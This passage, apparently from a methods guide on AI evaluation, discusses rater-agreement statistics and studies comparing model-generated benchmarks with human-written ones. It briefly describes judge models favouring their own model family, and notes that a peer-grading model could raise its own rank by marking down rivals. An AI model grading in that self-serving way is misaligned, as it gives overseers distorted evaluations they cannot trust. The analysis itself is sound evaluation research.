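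The Pearson correlation was only 0.74 because the gaps between the ratings differed. The third and fourth agents were one point apart on Search Arena and 83 points apart on DR-Arena. Search Arena's second, third and fourth agents were within four points of one another. By the earlier formula for Elo contests, distinguishing a four-point gap from zero takes about 29,000 decisive votes. If a repeat of the human vote had reversed the order of these three agents, DR-Arena's Spearman correlation would have fallen to 0.71 with no change in its own ratings.

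The small number of agents also weakens comparisons between versions of DR-Arena. Without the grading criteria, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.83, which Gao and colleagues treat as evidence that the criteria matter. With six agents, two more swaps between neighbours in the ranking can cause a drop of that size. They also report a correlation of 0.76 between BrowseComp and Search Arena, based on five agents, for which the same rough method gives an interval from −0.4 to 0.99. Adding more tasks would make the agents' ratings more precise, but it wouldn't show how the two leaderboards would order other agents. With 30 agents, a correlation of 0.94 would have an interval of about 0.88 to 0.97.

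## Reliability across raters

Adding tasks or repeating runs doesn't remove an error that a rater makes every time. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge about 500 pairs of answers three times, and its verdict never changed on any pair. Across their full sample, however, its verdicts agreed only weakly with human votes. A tester therefore needs to know whether different raters agree about individual answers, whether they produce the same ranking of models, and whether they are right, because raters can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

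### Agreement on single answers

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. For a larger panel, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* averages this share over every pair of raters. Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but chance can make it high. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree, on average, on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

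Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, tested seven models on tasks from researchers' real projects, using checklists of pass-or-fail items. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, gave 9,874 paired verdicts:

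| | Qwen passes | Qwen fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek passes | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek fails | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agree on 9,159 verdicts, or 92.8%. DeepSeek passes 82.1% of the items and Qwen 88.0%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.821 × 0.880 + 0.179 × 0.120, or about 0.744. Kappa is (0.9276 − 0.7443)/(1 − 0.7443) = 0.717.

When the two judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, disagreed about an item, Qwen passed it and DeepSeek failed it 91% of the time. The judges therefore differ mainly in strictness, and a stricter judge lowers every model's score but needn't change the order. On 20 tasks that both judges graded, their rankings of the seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, meaning that two adjacent models swapped places.

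That ranking uses the average share of checklist items passed. The benchmark's stricter measure counts a task only if every item passes, so one disputed item can change the result for a whole task. Across three judges, the average correlation was 0.95 for the average share and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Neither figure shows which judge was right, because Lin and colleagues had no human labels. Each judge was also related to at least one of the seven models.

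Kappa compares two raters who sort answers into categories. Other data need other measures:

| Measure | Data it suits | Average value if ratings are random |
|---|---|---:|
| Percentage agreement | Categories, as a first look | Depends on the pass rates |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scales, any number of raters, gaps allowed | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | 0 |
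| Kendall's W | Complete rankings by m raters | 1/m |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The tester chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts, so a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 can count less than one between 1 and 5. Alpha is useful for human panels because it can be computed with missing grades, and each person on a panel usually grades only some of the answers.

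The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers. A common version counts both strictness and random error against the raters:

ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

Averaging over k raters raises the single-rater ICC to k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, applied to any number of raters instead of two halves of a test. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports an ICC of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average, as the formula predicts for three raters. Readers need to know whether a reported ICC is for one rater or for the average.

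An ordinary correlation does not measure how strict a rater is. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test that compared their kappa with the agreement between people.

Kendall's W compares the rankings of n models by m raters. With Rᵢ for the sum of the ranks that model i receives and R̄ for the average of these sums,

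W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 when all rankings are identical. For m raters, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is easier to compare with other results. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports a W of 0.984 for four judges, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.98.

### Why raters who disagree can produce the same ranking

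Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked 105 computer scientists to compare research proposals written by 24 AI systems. When two experts judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Rankings of the systems based on a random half of the experts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all the experts. The overlap between each half and the full panel inflates this figure somewhat, but the ranking was still much more stable than individual judgments.

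The reason is that averaging cancels independent errors. A rater's score for an answer can be split into four parts:

score = quality + rater's strictness + rater's bias for this model + random error

Averaging a rater's scores over n answers shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√n. It doesn't remove the rater's strictness, but that affects all models equally. It also doesn't remove any bias for a particular model, which can change the ranking.

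A rater that makes fewer errors on individual contests can still rank the models wrongly if its errors favor one model. In the invented example, M1 should win 54.3% of its contests with M4 on the human-designed benchmark. If one rater gives the wrong verdict in a random 20% of contests, M1 still wins 52.6%, so enough contests will put it ahead. Suppose a second rater's only error is to give M4 a tenth of the contests that M1 should have won. This rater is wrong in only 5.4% of contests, but M1's share falls to 48.9%, so adding contests makes it more likely that M4 comes out ahead.

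Han and Kim tested this on real models by having five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests again, each of which already had one human vote. The last two columns show how much larger a share of the available points each judge gave to a company's models than human voters did.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Anthropic's models | Google's models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
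| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | −11.0 points | +15.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −10.4 points | +12.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +7.2 points | +9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +10.1 points | +8.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | +24.5 points | −11.4 points |

All five kappas are low, partly because Han and Kim excluded contests that people called ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The judges' rankings varied much more in how closely they matched the human ranking of nine models. Flash-Lite's and Haiku's were close to it, while Luna's was only weakly related to it.

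The two judges with the best rankings, Flash-Lite and Haiku, both favoured Google's models and marked down Anthropic's. Human voters had already ranked Google's models first and fourth and Anthropic's three models last, so this bias mostly widened the gaps between models rather than changing their order. Luna had the opposite bias, which overturned the human order. A high rank correlation can therefore hide a large bias if it happens to favour models already near the top, and the same judge could rank another set of models badly.

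Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reliably found that winner for 22 of them with only 25 verdicts per pair, but Luna failed on 16 even with up to 100. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Human votes record users' preferences, and users don't always prefer the more accurate answer.

### Why a panel may not help

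Averaging over several raters reduces their biases if the biases differ. If they all favour the same models, the average does too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families repeated one another's mistakes. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. With an average correlation of φ between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth

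k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge.

Such shared mistakes need not distort a leaderboard, because they may affect all models alike. But they make unanimity weaker evidence than it seems, as Ding (2026) also argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In Han and Kim's study, the judges Flash-Lite and Haiku come from different companies, yet each put only one pair of models in the wrong order, and it was the same pair. A majority vote of all five judges agreed less with the human ranking (tau = 0.78) than either of these two did alone.

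Judges can also favour answers from their own model family. Measuring this bias requires separating it from quality, since a judge may prefer those answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

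Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference for Yi was also 7.6. All four judges scored their own family higher than the other judges did, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. That would create a gap of about 47 Elo points between two equal models, more than the gap between M1 and M4. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found family bias, using expert human ratings of nine models' answers to account for quality.

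### When the same models write, grade and compete

A generated benchmark gives a model more ways to influence its own rank. The model may write tasks that suit it, repeat its own mistakes in the answer key, and score answers in its own style higher. If related models are also ranked, the benchmark can favour the whole family even when no model grades itself.

In *PersistBench*, the models used to create and grade the tasks partly overlapped with the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate tasks, and two newer Gemini models were among the 18 tested. Kimi-K2-Thinking helped select and expand the tasks, graded the answers, and was itself tested. People checked all 500 tasks, which guards against unnatural tasks but not against a grading model that favors certain answers.

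A crossed design separates the effects of the generator, the model and the rater. Every model answers tasks from every generator, and every rater grades answers from every combination of generator and model. For example, four generators could write 50 tasks each to the same specification. Eight models would then produce 1,600 answers, and five model raters would give 8,000 grades. People could grade ten answers from each of the 32 combinations of generator and model. Having two people grade each answer would take 640 human grades and show how well people agree.

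The raters should not see the models' names, and the order of the answers should vary. The tester then makes three comparisons:

- To detect favouritism by a rater, subtract each rater's average score to remove strictness, then compare related and unrelated raters' scores for the same answers.
- To detect an advantage from the tasks, subtract each generator's average score to remove difficulty, then compare a model's results on tasks by related and unrelated generators.
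- To detect a preference that all the model raters share, compare their average with the human grades for each model.

The last comparison requires people, because agreement among models cannot reveal a bias they share. Dropping each generator and each rater in turn then shows whether the leaderboard depends on any one of them.

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to this one. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. Self-grades didn't count. The judges differed markedly in strictness, but adjusting for this left the ranking almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Even with self-grades excluded, a biased model can still raise its own rank by marking down its rivals.

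The correlation between judges' scores averaged 0.61 over the 66 pairs of judges, but it varied widely from pair to pair, so the average isn't enough. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six general-purpose judges had fair to substantial agreement with one another, but Prometheus-2, a model specialised in judging, had a kappa of only 0.01 to 0.07 with each of them. If every pair among the six had a kappa of 0.60 and Prometheus-2 had 0.04 with each of them, the average over all 21 pairs would be 0.44. A reader who saw only that average would think the whole panel agreed moderately and would miss the outlier.

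A better way to report agreement is a grid with a row and a column for every rater, including the humans. The cells above the diagonal can show kappa on single answers, and those below can show tau between the raters' model rankings. A rater that disagrees with the rest isn't necessarily wrong, because the others may share a bias. Determining which rater is right requires answers with known solutions or careful human grading.

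### How much the human checks show

PersistBench's Elo ratings of eight models are based on 150 judgements by six annotators. The correlation between these ratings and the models' automatically measured failure rates was −0.896 on tests of whether models bring up irrelevant memories and −0.884 on tests of whether they flatter users' beliefs. The correlations are negative because models with higher Elo ratings tended to fail less often.

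These correlations are strong, but with eight models the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.98 to −0.52. The models' failure rates on irrelevant memories also ranged from 4% to 91%, which makes a strong correlation more likely. The judge and a human annotator agreed on individual answers with kappas of 0.57 and 0.54 for the two kinds of test, based on about 50 answers each. The check supports using the benchmark to tell good models from bad ones, but gives little evidence about whether it can rank models with similar failure rates.

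Margalit and colleagues' human check covered more answers but had only one annotator, who was also one of the researchers. Over 540 responses to 45 questions, the annotator's scores correlated at 0.52 with the average peer scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models' average peer scores correlated at 0.90 with their accuracy.

The 0.90 compares 12 models' averages over 264 questions, so most random errors cancel, while the 0.52 compares single responses. The annotator also gave about 90% of the responses in the wider audit at least 7 out of 10, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. One person's scores also contain noise, but nobody can say how much without a second annotator. The 0.52 is compatible with a good ranking of the 12 models on the generated questions, but it doesn't show that the ranking is good.

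### Disagreement about taste

Low agreement can reflect differences in taste rather than poor rating. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, asked 28 creative professionals to compare and rate AI-made designs at three stages of work. For advertising images, agreement (Kendall's W) rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.44 for mock-ups and 0.55 for final refinements, as raters paid more attention to shared standards such as readable typography. For web landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.29, then rose only to 0.33. By the final stage, all four models made usable pages, and raters increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

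The study assigned five raters to each type of design. Random rankings from five raters would average a Kendall's W of 0.20, and a W of 0.29 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of only 0.12 between raters. Raters agreed more about whether a design followed the instructions than about its visual appeal. One reviewer thought an advertising image looked like luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap.

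A low W can mean that raters have different tastes or that they can barely tell the designs apart. The second cause may explain part of the result, since the final landing pages all had average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5. Asking the same people again after a delay would help separate the two causes, because people with different tastes would repeat their own choices, while people who were guessing would change theirs.

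Where tastes differ, more raters will make the average ranking more precise but no more useful to any one buyer. If half of designers always prefer one model and half always prefer another, the two models get equal ratings, although no designer considers them equal. Separate leaderboards for the two groups would be more informative, and a generated benchmark could match one but not the other.

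## What comparisons of generated and human-written tests have found

Generated benchmarks have ranked models almost exactly as human-written ones do in some studies, and no better than chance in others. Agreement has been highest when a model writes short questions about a supplied document, and lowest when an agent has to invent a quick substitute for hours of programming work.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions about short passages and got a ranking close to that from human-written questions. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, rebuilt two reading tests, one of which preserved the original ranking of models. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search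 documents before answering. They found that generated and human-written tests ranked search settings similarly, but not language models. Zheng and colleagues got results that varied by subject in the BenchBench study. Zhu and colleagues, who tried to use agents to replace two programming benchmarks, found the weakest agreement.

| Study | Question writer | Reference | Systems ranked | Agreement |
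|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majurski and Matuszek | Five models, pooled | Human questions from 12 datasets | 13 models | Spearman 0.91 (multiple choice), 0.61 (open-ended) |
| Majurski and Matuszek | gpt-oss-120b | Six subjects of MMLU-Pro | 13 models | Spearman 0.83 |
| Gill and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | DROP | 5 models | Spearman 1.00 |
| Gill and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | CondaQA | 5 models | Spearman −0.36 |
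| van Elburg and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four question sets | 4 search settings | Average Kendall 0.84 on the best measure |
| van Elburg and colleagues | GPT-4o | Four question sets | 5 models | Kendall inconsistent, sometimes negative |
| Zheng and colleagues | Six to eight models, separately | Original benchmark or a consensus ranking | 10 to 12 models | Kendall varies sharply by subject |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five agents, separately | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 models | Pairwise accuracy 41% to 69% |

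### Questions written from a supplied passage

Majurski and Matuszek took 100 samples from each of 12 datasets in which people had written questions about passages, such as Wikipedia paragraphs and medical abstracts. For each passage, a model listed topics that would make good exam questions, then wrote a question on each topic. Thirteen models answered both the generated and the human-written questions without seeing the passages.

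The main comparison pools multiple-choice questions written by five models. The pooled questions' ranking of the tested models had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from human-written questions. The rough formula used earlier for DR-Arena gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.97. The Pearson correlation between accuracies was lower, at 0.74, but it treats every combination of model and dataset as a separate point. The Spearman correlation uses each tested model's average over all 12 datasets, which cancels much of the noise in single datasets. A company that generates one test from its own documents has no other datasets to average over, so it should expect a rank correlation below 0.91.

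The Pearson correlation can also be high when the generated test ranks models poorly. If every model scores lower on the medical questions than on the trivia questions in both versions, the points will lie near a rising line even if the order of the models within each dataset is random. This may explain why the Spearman correlation fell to 0.61 on open-ended questions, which models answer in their own words, while the Pearson correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.72.

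In Majurski and Matuszek's figures, open-ended questions gave a lower rank correlation for 10 of the 13 models that wrote questions. This seems to contradict their claim that their findings hold for both formats. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the interval for the correlation of 0.61 runs from 0.05 to 0.88.

Many of the human-written questions in this study made sense only beside their passage, such as "What day was the game played on?", so Llama-4-Maverick rewrote them to stand alone. For most datasets, a model also wrote the wrong answer options. Both versions of the multiple-choice test therefore contained model-written options, which could have raised the agreement. Llama-4-Maverick was also the best single writer of multiple-choice questions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The results hardly changed when two other models did the rewriting, so its high score probably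 doesn't come from using the same model to rewrite the human-written questions and generate new ones.

A second experiment was harder because gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the questions, never saw the material behind the human-written ones. Majurski and Matuszek gave it open textbooks in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology, and compared the resulting tests with the same six subjects in MMLU-Pro. The Spearman correlation was 0.83 and the Pearson correlation 0.78. The researchers also read 120 of the generated questions and found that 111 were well formed and had a correct answer. The 7.5% error rate may not change the ranking if the faulty questions lower every model's score by about the same amount.

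The 13 models in both experiments ranged from small ones with three or four billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Such a wide range of ability makes an order easier to reproduce, and many buyers will be comparing models that are closer in ability. Majurski and Matuszek say that their method isn't yet suitable for the very strongest models.

### The choice of question writer

Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. The table shows five of the 13 writers that Majurski and Matuszek tried.

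| Question writer | Pearson, multiple choice | Spearman, multiple choice | Spearman, open-ended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

With 13 ranked models, a difference between 0.80 and 0.88 means little, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.92 is hard to attribute to chance. The smallest models wrote noticeably less accurate answer keys. But stronger models did not always do better, since gpt-4.1 did worse than gemma-3-27b on all three measures.

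The questions from gpt-4.1-mini were so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. They were also very long. A stand-alone question needs some background, but these included so much that the details probably pointed to the answer. Across all the models used to generate questions, Majurski and Matuszek saw a rough trend in which longer questions were easier than the human-written ones.

Length alone can't explain why generated questions are easier, because Gill and colleagues found easy generated questions that were shorter than the human-written ones. On CondaQA, which tests whether models understand negation, generated questions averaged 18 words and human-written ones 27. The models could read the passage, so the extra words in the human-written questions weren't needed for background and often set up a situation to reason about. For example, one passage explains that the star Sigma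 Octantis lies more than a degree from the south celestial pole and is barely visible on a clear night. A person asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to steer to within one degree, which requires both facts to answer. The generated question asked whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or near city lights, which requires little more than common sense.

### Easier tests and the order of models

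Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate questions in several steps, because the instructions originally given to human question writers worked badly as prompts. For each passage, the model wrote eight candidate questions, and further model calls filtered out those that broke the rules. One of the researchers then selected the valid questions. Paid annotators answered them, and a question stayed in the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed.

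DROP's questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison. Five models ranked in the same order on its human-written and generated versions: o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. A random order would match 1 time in 120. But the generated version was much easier, with scores for overlap with the correct answer 21 points higher on average and at least 16 points higher for every model.

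A stricter DROP measure gives credit only if a model correctly answers both a question and a variant of it with an added reasoning step. On this measure, the Spearman correlation between model rankings on the generated and human-written versions was 0.82, because Llama dropped below Qwen on the generated version.

The results for CondaQA look far worse. Its strictest measure uses bundles of four passages: the original, a paraphrase, a version that changes what the negation applies to, and a version without the negation. A model gets credit for a bundle only if it answers the same question correctly for all four. Llama-3.3-70B came first on the human-written bundles with 51.2% and last on the generated ones with 36.4%. The Spearman correlation between the five models' scores on the human-written and generated bundles is −0.36.

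That reversal comes from only 44 generated bundles and, judging by the percentages, 43 human-written ones. On the human-written bundles, the four models other than Llama got 16, 17, 17 and 18 right, so their order was close to arbitrary. Llama went from four bundles ahead of o3-mini to seven behind, a change of 25 percentage points in the gap. If all the results were independent, the standard error of this change would be about 15 points. The true error is probably smaller because both models answered the same bundles, but the reversal still isn't firmly established.

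The way the researchers asked the questions also affected the results. In the main test, each model answered questions about all four passages in one conversation. Llama's lead had depended on seeing the related passages together, and its score on the human-written bundles fell from 51.2% to 27.9% when Gill and colleagues used a separate conversation for each passage. The Spearman correlation between the two versions rose to 0.62 with this change.

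Using separate conversations did not fix the ranking by plain accuracy on the original passages, where the correlation was −0.34. But on the generated version, the five models got between 47 and 49 of 59 questions right, a spread too small to confirm or contradict any ranking.

Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even if the only aim is to rank models. Their evidence that the generated tests were easier is stronger than their evidence that the models' order changed. But the two problems are related, because an easy test brings the models' scores closer together, so small chance differences can change their order.

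Expert inspection didn't reveal the difference in difficulty. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated items with human-written ones without knowing which were which. They judged the generated items valid more often in four of six categories. For example, they judged 77% of the generated CondaQA paraphrases valid, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated items followed the written rules more literally, while people interpreted them more loosely and added complications.

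### Search settings and language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. A company setting up such a system has to choose how many passages to retrieve and which model to use. Van Elburg and colleagues found that a generated test was useful for only one of these choices.

The researchers used two public datasets based on Wikipedia and two from the software company Pega, whose human questions came from real users. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each dataset from sampled documents, and the researchers did not filter them. The reference tests had 94 to 100 questions each. The reference answers for the Pega datasets were also partly machine-made, because people edited answers from existing question-answering systems.

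The first experiment compared four systems that used the same language model and differed only in their search settings. One retrieved a single passage, another up to five, and a third up to ten. The fourth always retrieved ten, however poorly they matched the question. When the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference answer, the Kendall correlation between the rankings from the generated and human-written tests averaged 0.84 over the four collections. With two other measures of similarity to the reference answer, it averaged 0.67. Four systems form six pairs, so 0.67 corresponds to an average of one reversed pair per collection.

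This ranking was fairly easy to reproduce. Retrieving more passages usually led to better answers on both kinds of test, so any test where extra context helps would give much the same order.

The generated and human-written tests barely agreed on context precision, which measures whether the search puts relevant passages near the top. The average correlation was 0.08. GPT-4o had written each question from one document, and the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer it, so all four settings scored well. Real users asked vaguer questions, and on most of the human tests the system that retrieved only one passage did clearly worse. A company that relied on the generated questions could wrongly conclude that retrieving one passage was enough.

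The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter Llama and Claude 3 Haiku. The Llama model was missing from one collection. Some combinations of measure and collection still gave moderate or strong correlations, but others gave correlations that were near zero or negative, with no consistent pattern.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. The generated questions were more specific than the human ones, and GPT-4o's style in the reference answers may have favoured some models. Style would matter less in the first experiment, where the same model wrote all the answers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use the reference answers. Noise is another candidate. Each test had about 100 questions, and the researchers did not calculate how much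 the rankings would change with a different sample.

### Agreement that changes with the subject

Zheng and colleagues generated 16,669 questions and kept 14,893 after filtering. The questions came in nine variants that covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some variants were in Chinese, and some were based on benchmarks with images. Six models each wrote a test for every variant, and two more wrote tests for computer science in English. Ten to twelve models answered the questions.

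Rankings were stable across question writers in some variants and unstable in others. Zheng and colleagues link the instability to ambiguous questions and low discrimination. Discrimination is the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well on the rest of the test. It averaged between 0.27 and 0.43 on the Chinese computer science tests, depending on the writer, but was only 0.11 to 0.24 on one set of medical tests. Writers with more unusable questions also tended to produce less discriminating tests.

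Low difficulty may have contributed, because the panel answered 81% to 86% of each writer's questions correctly, averaged over all variants, and that leaves limited room to separate ten models. Outright mistakes seem to have been rarer. Two people checked 146 of the questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of those.

The Kendall correlations in this study could measure agreement with either the original benchmark's ranking or a consensus ranking from the generated tests. Agreement with a consensus would show only that different writers' tests rank models alike, and those tests could all share the same error.

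Zheng and colleagues also checked whether models do better on questions from their own family. On the English computer science tests, GPT models were 2.6 percentage points more accurate on GPT's questions than on other families' questions, while Claude was 9.1 points less accurate on its own. Difficulty explains part of Claude's gap, since the whole panel scored about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on the average of the other writers'. The remaining gap of about 6 points depends on Claude's average over 243 answers to its own questions, which has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Qwen models were 3.1 points less accurate on their own questions, but those were about 4 points harder for everyone, so adjusting for difficulty leaves no sign of a disadvantage.

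In *AutoBench*, Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models take turns writing tasks, answer all of them and grade one another. After 40 rounds, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 with a single judge. With only 12 models, the rough interval for 0.78 runs from 0.34 to 0.94, though Loi and colleagues present the difference as a clear benefit of using many judges. They also warn that models that judge one another could reinforce shared weaknesses.

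### Cheap substitutes for long programming tasks

Short questions about a passage resemble the human-written questions they stand in for, but Zhu and colleagues set their agents a much harder job. The agents had to replace two benchmarks of many-step tasks with about 50 tasks that a model could answer in a single response. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems in software projects for models to fix. The other, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line.

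Each agent had 16 hours. It received the reference scores of seven models, along with records of their attempts, and could test those models on its draft tasks as often as time allowed. After each round, a program reported how well the draft reproduced the known ranking. Zhu and colleagues held out three more models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. At the end, they collected new answers from all ten models.

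Five agents each built a substitute for each of the two references, for ten runs in total. Pairwise accuracy ranged from 41% to 69%. Across all runs, the generated benchmarks put 232 of 435 pairs in the right order, or 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 56% for pairs of visible models and 51% for pairs with at least one held-out model.

The best result, 69%, came from Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench. A random order of ten models would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and this was the best of ten attempts. Differences this close to chance can't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that agents which are better at coding and research also build better benchmarks.

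One obstacle was that single-response programming tasks are easy for current models. In Claude Opus 4.7's first draft for SWE-bench, all seven visible models got full marks on 42 of the 50 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same problem with Terminal-Bench and switched to puzzles, such as writing programs that print their own source code or contain no vowels. These puzzles can separate models, but the skill they test may have little to do with success on a command line.

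Some of the verifiers were also defective. GPT-5.4's benchmark for Terminal-Bench included a sensible task, writing a function that merges overlapping intervals, with a sensible reference answer. But none of the verifier's six scoring rules applied to this task, so any answer that wasn't blank earned 0.1. The spread of the ten models' scores was only 6% of the spread on the reference benchmark. In another run, GPT-5.4 wrote a verifier that looked for keywords, signs of code and a suitable length. Zhu and colleagues gave it answers made of keywords, an empty function and padding, and these scored highly.

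The reference may have contributed to the poor results on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute differed from the reference scores by only 3 percentage points on average, but the substitute put 57% of model pairs in the wrong order. This can happen only if the models' reference scores were close together, and even a good substitute would order many such pairs differently. OpenAI has also found that leading models had already seen some of this benchmark's problems.

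### Why agreement on visible models is weak evidence

The agents' results looked much better during construction than in the final test. The table shows the best pairwise accuracy that four runs reached during construction and their accuracy in the final test.

| Agent and reference | Visible models, during construction | Visible models, new answers | Pairs with a held-out model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
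| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 55% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 55% | 59% |

All four runs fell sharply on new answers from the same visible models, before any held-out models were compared. The first run shows how this can happen. DeepSeek-V4-Flash collected a large pool of tasks and kept nine on which the models' marks happened to match the known ranking. The system rejected this draft as too small, so the agent added 31 tasks on which every visible model scored the same. Only the original nine of the resulting 40 tasks affected the ranking. Because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, some of those nine had probably matched the known ranking by chance.

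With only seven models, a benchmark can rank most pairs correctly by luck. Seven models form 21 pairs, and a random order gets at least 17 of them right 3.5% of the time. But an agent that tries 20 unrelated versions of a benchmark has about an even chance that at least one will do this well. If it submits that version, the expected accuracy on pairs of new models is still 50%. Real drafts are not independent, because they share many of their tasks, but agents do try many drafts. GLM-5.2 tested seven ways of weighting its three scoring methods in one round and eight more in the next.

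This kind of selection can happen without bad intentions or a bad agent. A person who revised a test until it matched a known leaderboard would have the same problem, because the agreement would partly reflect how long they kept revising.

A generated benchmark may rank held-out models much less accurately than visible ones. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified correctly ordered 70% of the pairs of visible models, but only 3 of the 22 pairs (14%) that included a held-out model. These 22 pairs aren't independent, because each held-out model appears in up to nine of them. Placing three strong models near the bottom would be enough to reverse almost all of the pairs. A random order would do this badly only a few percent of the time, but one such result among ten runs isn't very surprising.

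Suppose the makers of the generated benchmark in the invented table had tuned it on M1, M2, M5, M6 and M7, and held out M3, M4 and M8. Both leaderboards order the five tuning models identically, so the makers could report 100% agreement on ten pairs. Pairwise accuracy on the 18 pairs that include a held-out model is 72%, because all five reversed pairs involve M3 or M4.

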